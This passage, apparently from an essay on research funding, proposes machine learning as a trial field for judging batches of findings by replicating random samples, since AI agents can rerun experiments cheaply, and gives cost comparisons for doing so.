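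Machine learning would be a good field for a first trial because AI agents can often rerun the experiments. If each replication cost $100, judging a batch by a random sample of 35 findings would cost $3,500 instead of $2.6 million. A funder could also replicate all 1,000 findings in a batch for $100,000, then check how often random samples of 35 would have led to the right decision.
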